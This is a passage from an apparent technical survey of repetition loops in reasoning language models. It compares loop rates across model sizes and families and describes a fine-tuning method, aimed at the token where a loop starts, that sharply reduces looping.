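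Attention may help to sustain a loop once it has started. In the models Duan and colleagues studied, most of the attention went to the attention sinks at the start of the text and to the most recent tokens, a pattern they call V-shaped. This recency effect is normally harmless, but in a loop the last 128 tokens may contain only copies of the repeated text, and they receive an even larger share of attention. The researchers measured attention without altering it, so they have not shown that this pattern causes the loop to continue.

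### Whether larger models loop less

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while Duan and colleagues report no significant relation between looping and model size. Most of the disagreement disappears when the two kinds of loop are considered separately. The table shows Duan and colleagues' LoopBench rates at a temperature of 0.6.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Both |
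|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| The same, 14B | 19% | 37% | 56% |
| The same, 32B | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3 32B | 26% | 4% | 31% |

Statement loops become rarer with size in both families, as Pipis and colleagues would predict. In Qwen3, numerical loops become more common with size, which hides this trend when all loops are counted together. The difference between the families is also much larger than the effect of size, since the smallest Qwen3 model had far fewer statement loops than the largest distilled one. A comparison that pools many families will therefore find little relation between size and looping, even if size matters within each family.

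*Jais 3* (2026) provides a cleaner test of how model size affects looping. It covers six Arabic and English models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on nearly the same data, including many chains of thought. The researchers gave each model 3,061 prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and counted a loop when a unit of text occurred at least four times in a row and covered at least 60 characters. The smallest model looped in 31.1% of its responses and the largest in 5.4%. Fine-tuning raised the average rate across the six models from 8.2% to 13.8%, so training also affects looping at a given size.

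### Training on the token that starts a loop

The *Jais 3* team then removed most of these loops with a method from Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026). The method generates text from a model at low temperatures, finds the loops, and locates the token where the first repetition begins. In an early 2.6-billion-parameter Liquid AI model, these tokens were most often "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait". Training then raises the scores of up to 20 other tokens that were also plausible under the model at that position, relative to the score of the token that started the loop. A penalty keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their old values.

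Training stops early, when on average about 35% of the alternatives have become more likely than the loop-starting token, because Liquid AI found that longer training tended to create new loops. The table gives the share of looping responses in *Jais 3* before and after this step, and in the final models after reinforcement learning.

| Parameters | After fine-tuning | After training on loop starts | Final model |
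|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion, about 4 billion active per token | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion, about 23 billion active per token | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The relation between model size and looping disappears in the last two columns. Small models are more likely to loop after ordinary training, but their size does not make loops inevitable.

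Liquid AI reports that its method also lowered the looping rate of Qwen3.5 4B under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1% and raised its test scores, although the training contained nothing new about mathematics or code. At many of the points where a loop began, the model must therefore have had a workable next step among its less probable options. Hedging would produce this pattern, with the right step ranked below a return to earlier text.

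The training also changed which temperature worked best. Liquid AI's models had scored better at higher temperatures, mainly because they looped less, but after the training they did best close to greedy decoding and lost accuracy near a temperature of 1. Liquid AI tested only two small models, but *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) likewise attributes a reasoning model's poor greedy results to loops and to responses that reached the length limit. That model scored 61.7% on a mathematics test with greedy decoding and 73.3% at a temperature of 0.6.

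All these loop rates count repeated wording, so they can miss a model that keeps rephrasing the same thought. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* describes both kinds of loop in Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google. Asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for every remaining entry. Editing a few of the models' internal components cut such loops from 46 to 12 in 384 responses to prompts not used to choose the edits. But with a higher length limit, the two largest edited models still spent thousands of tokens repeatedly correcting a fact they could not recall.
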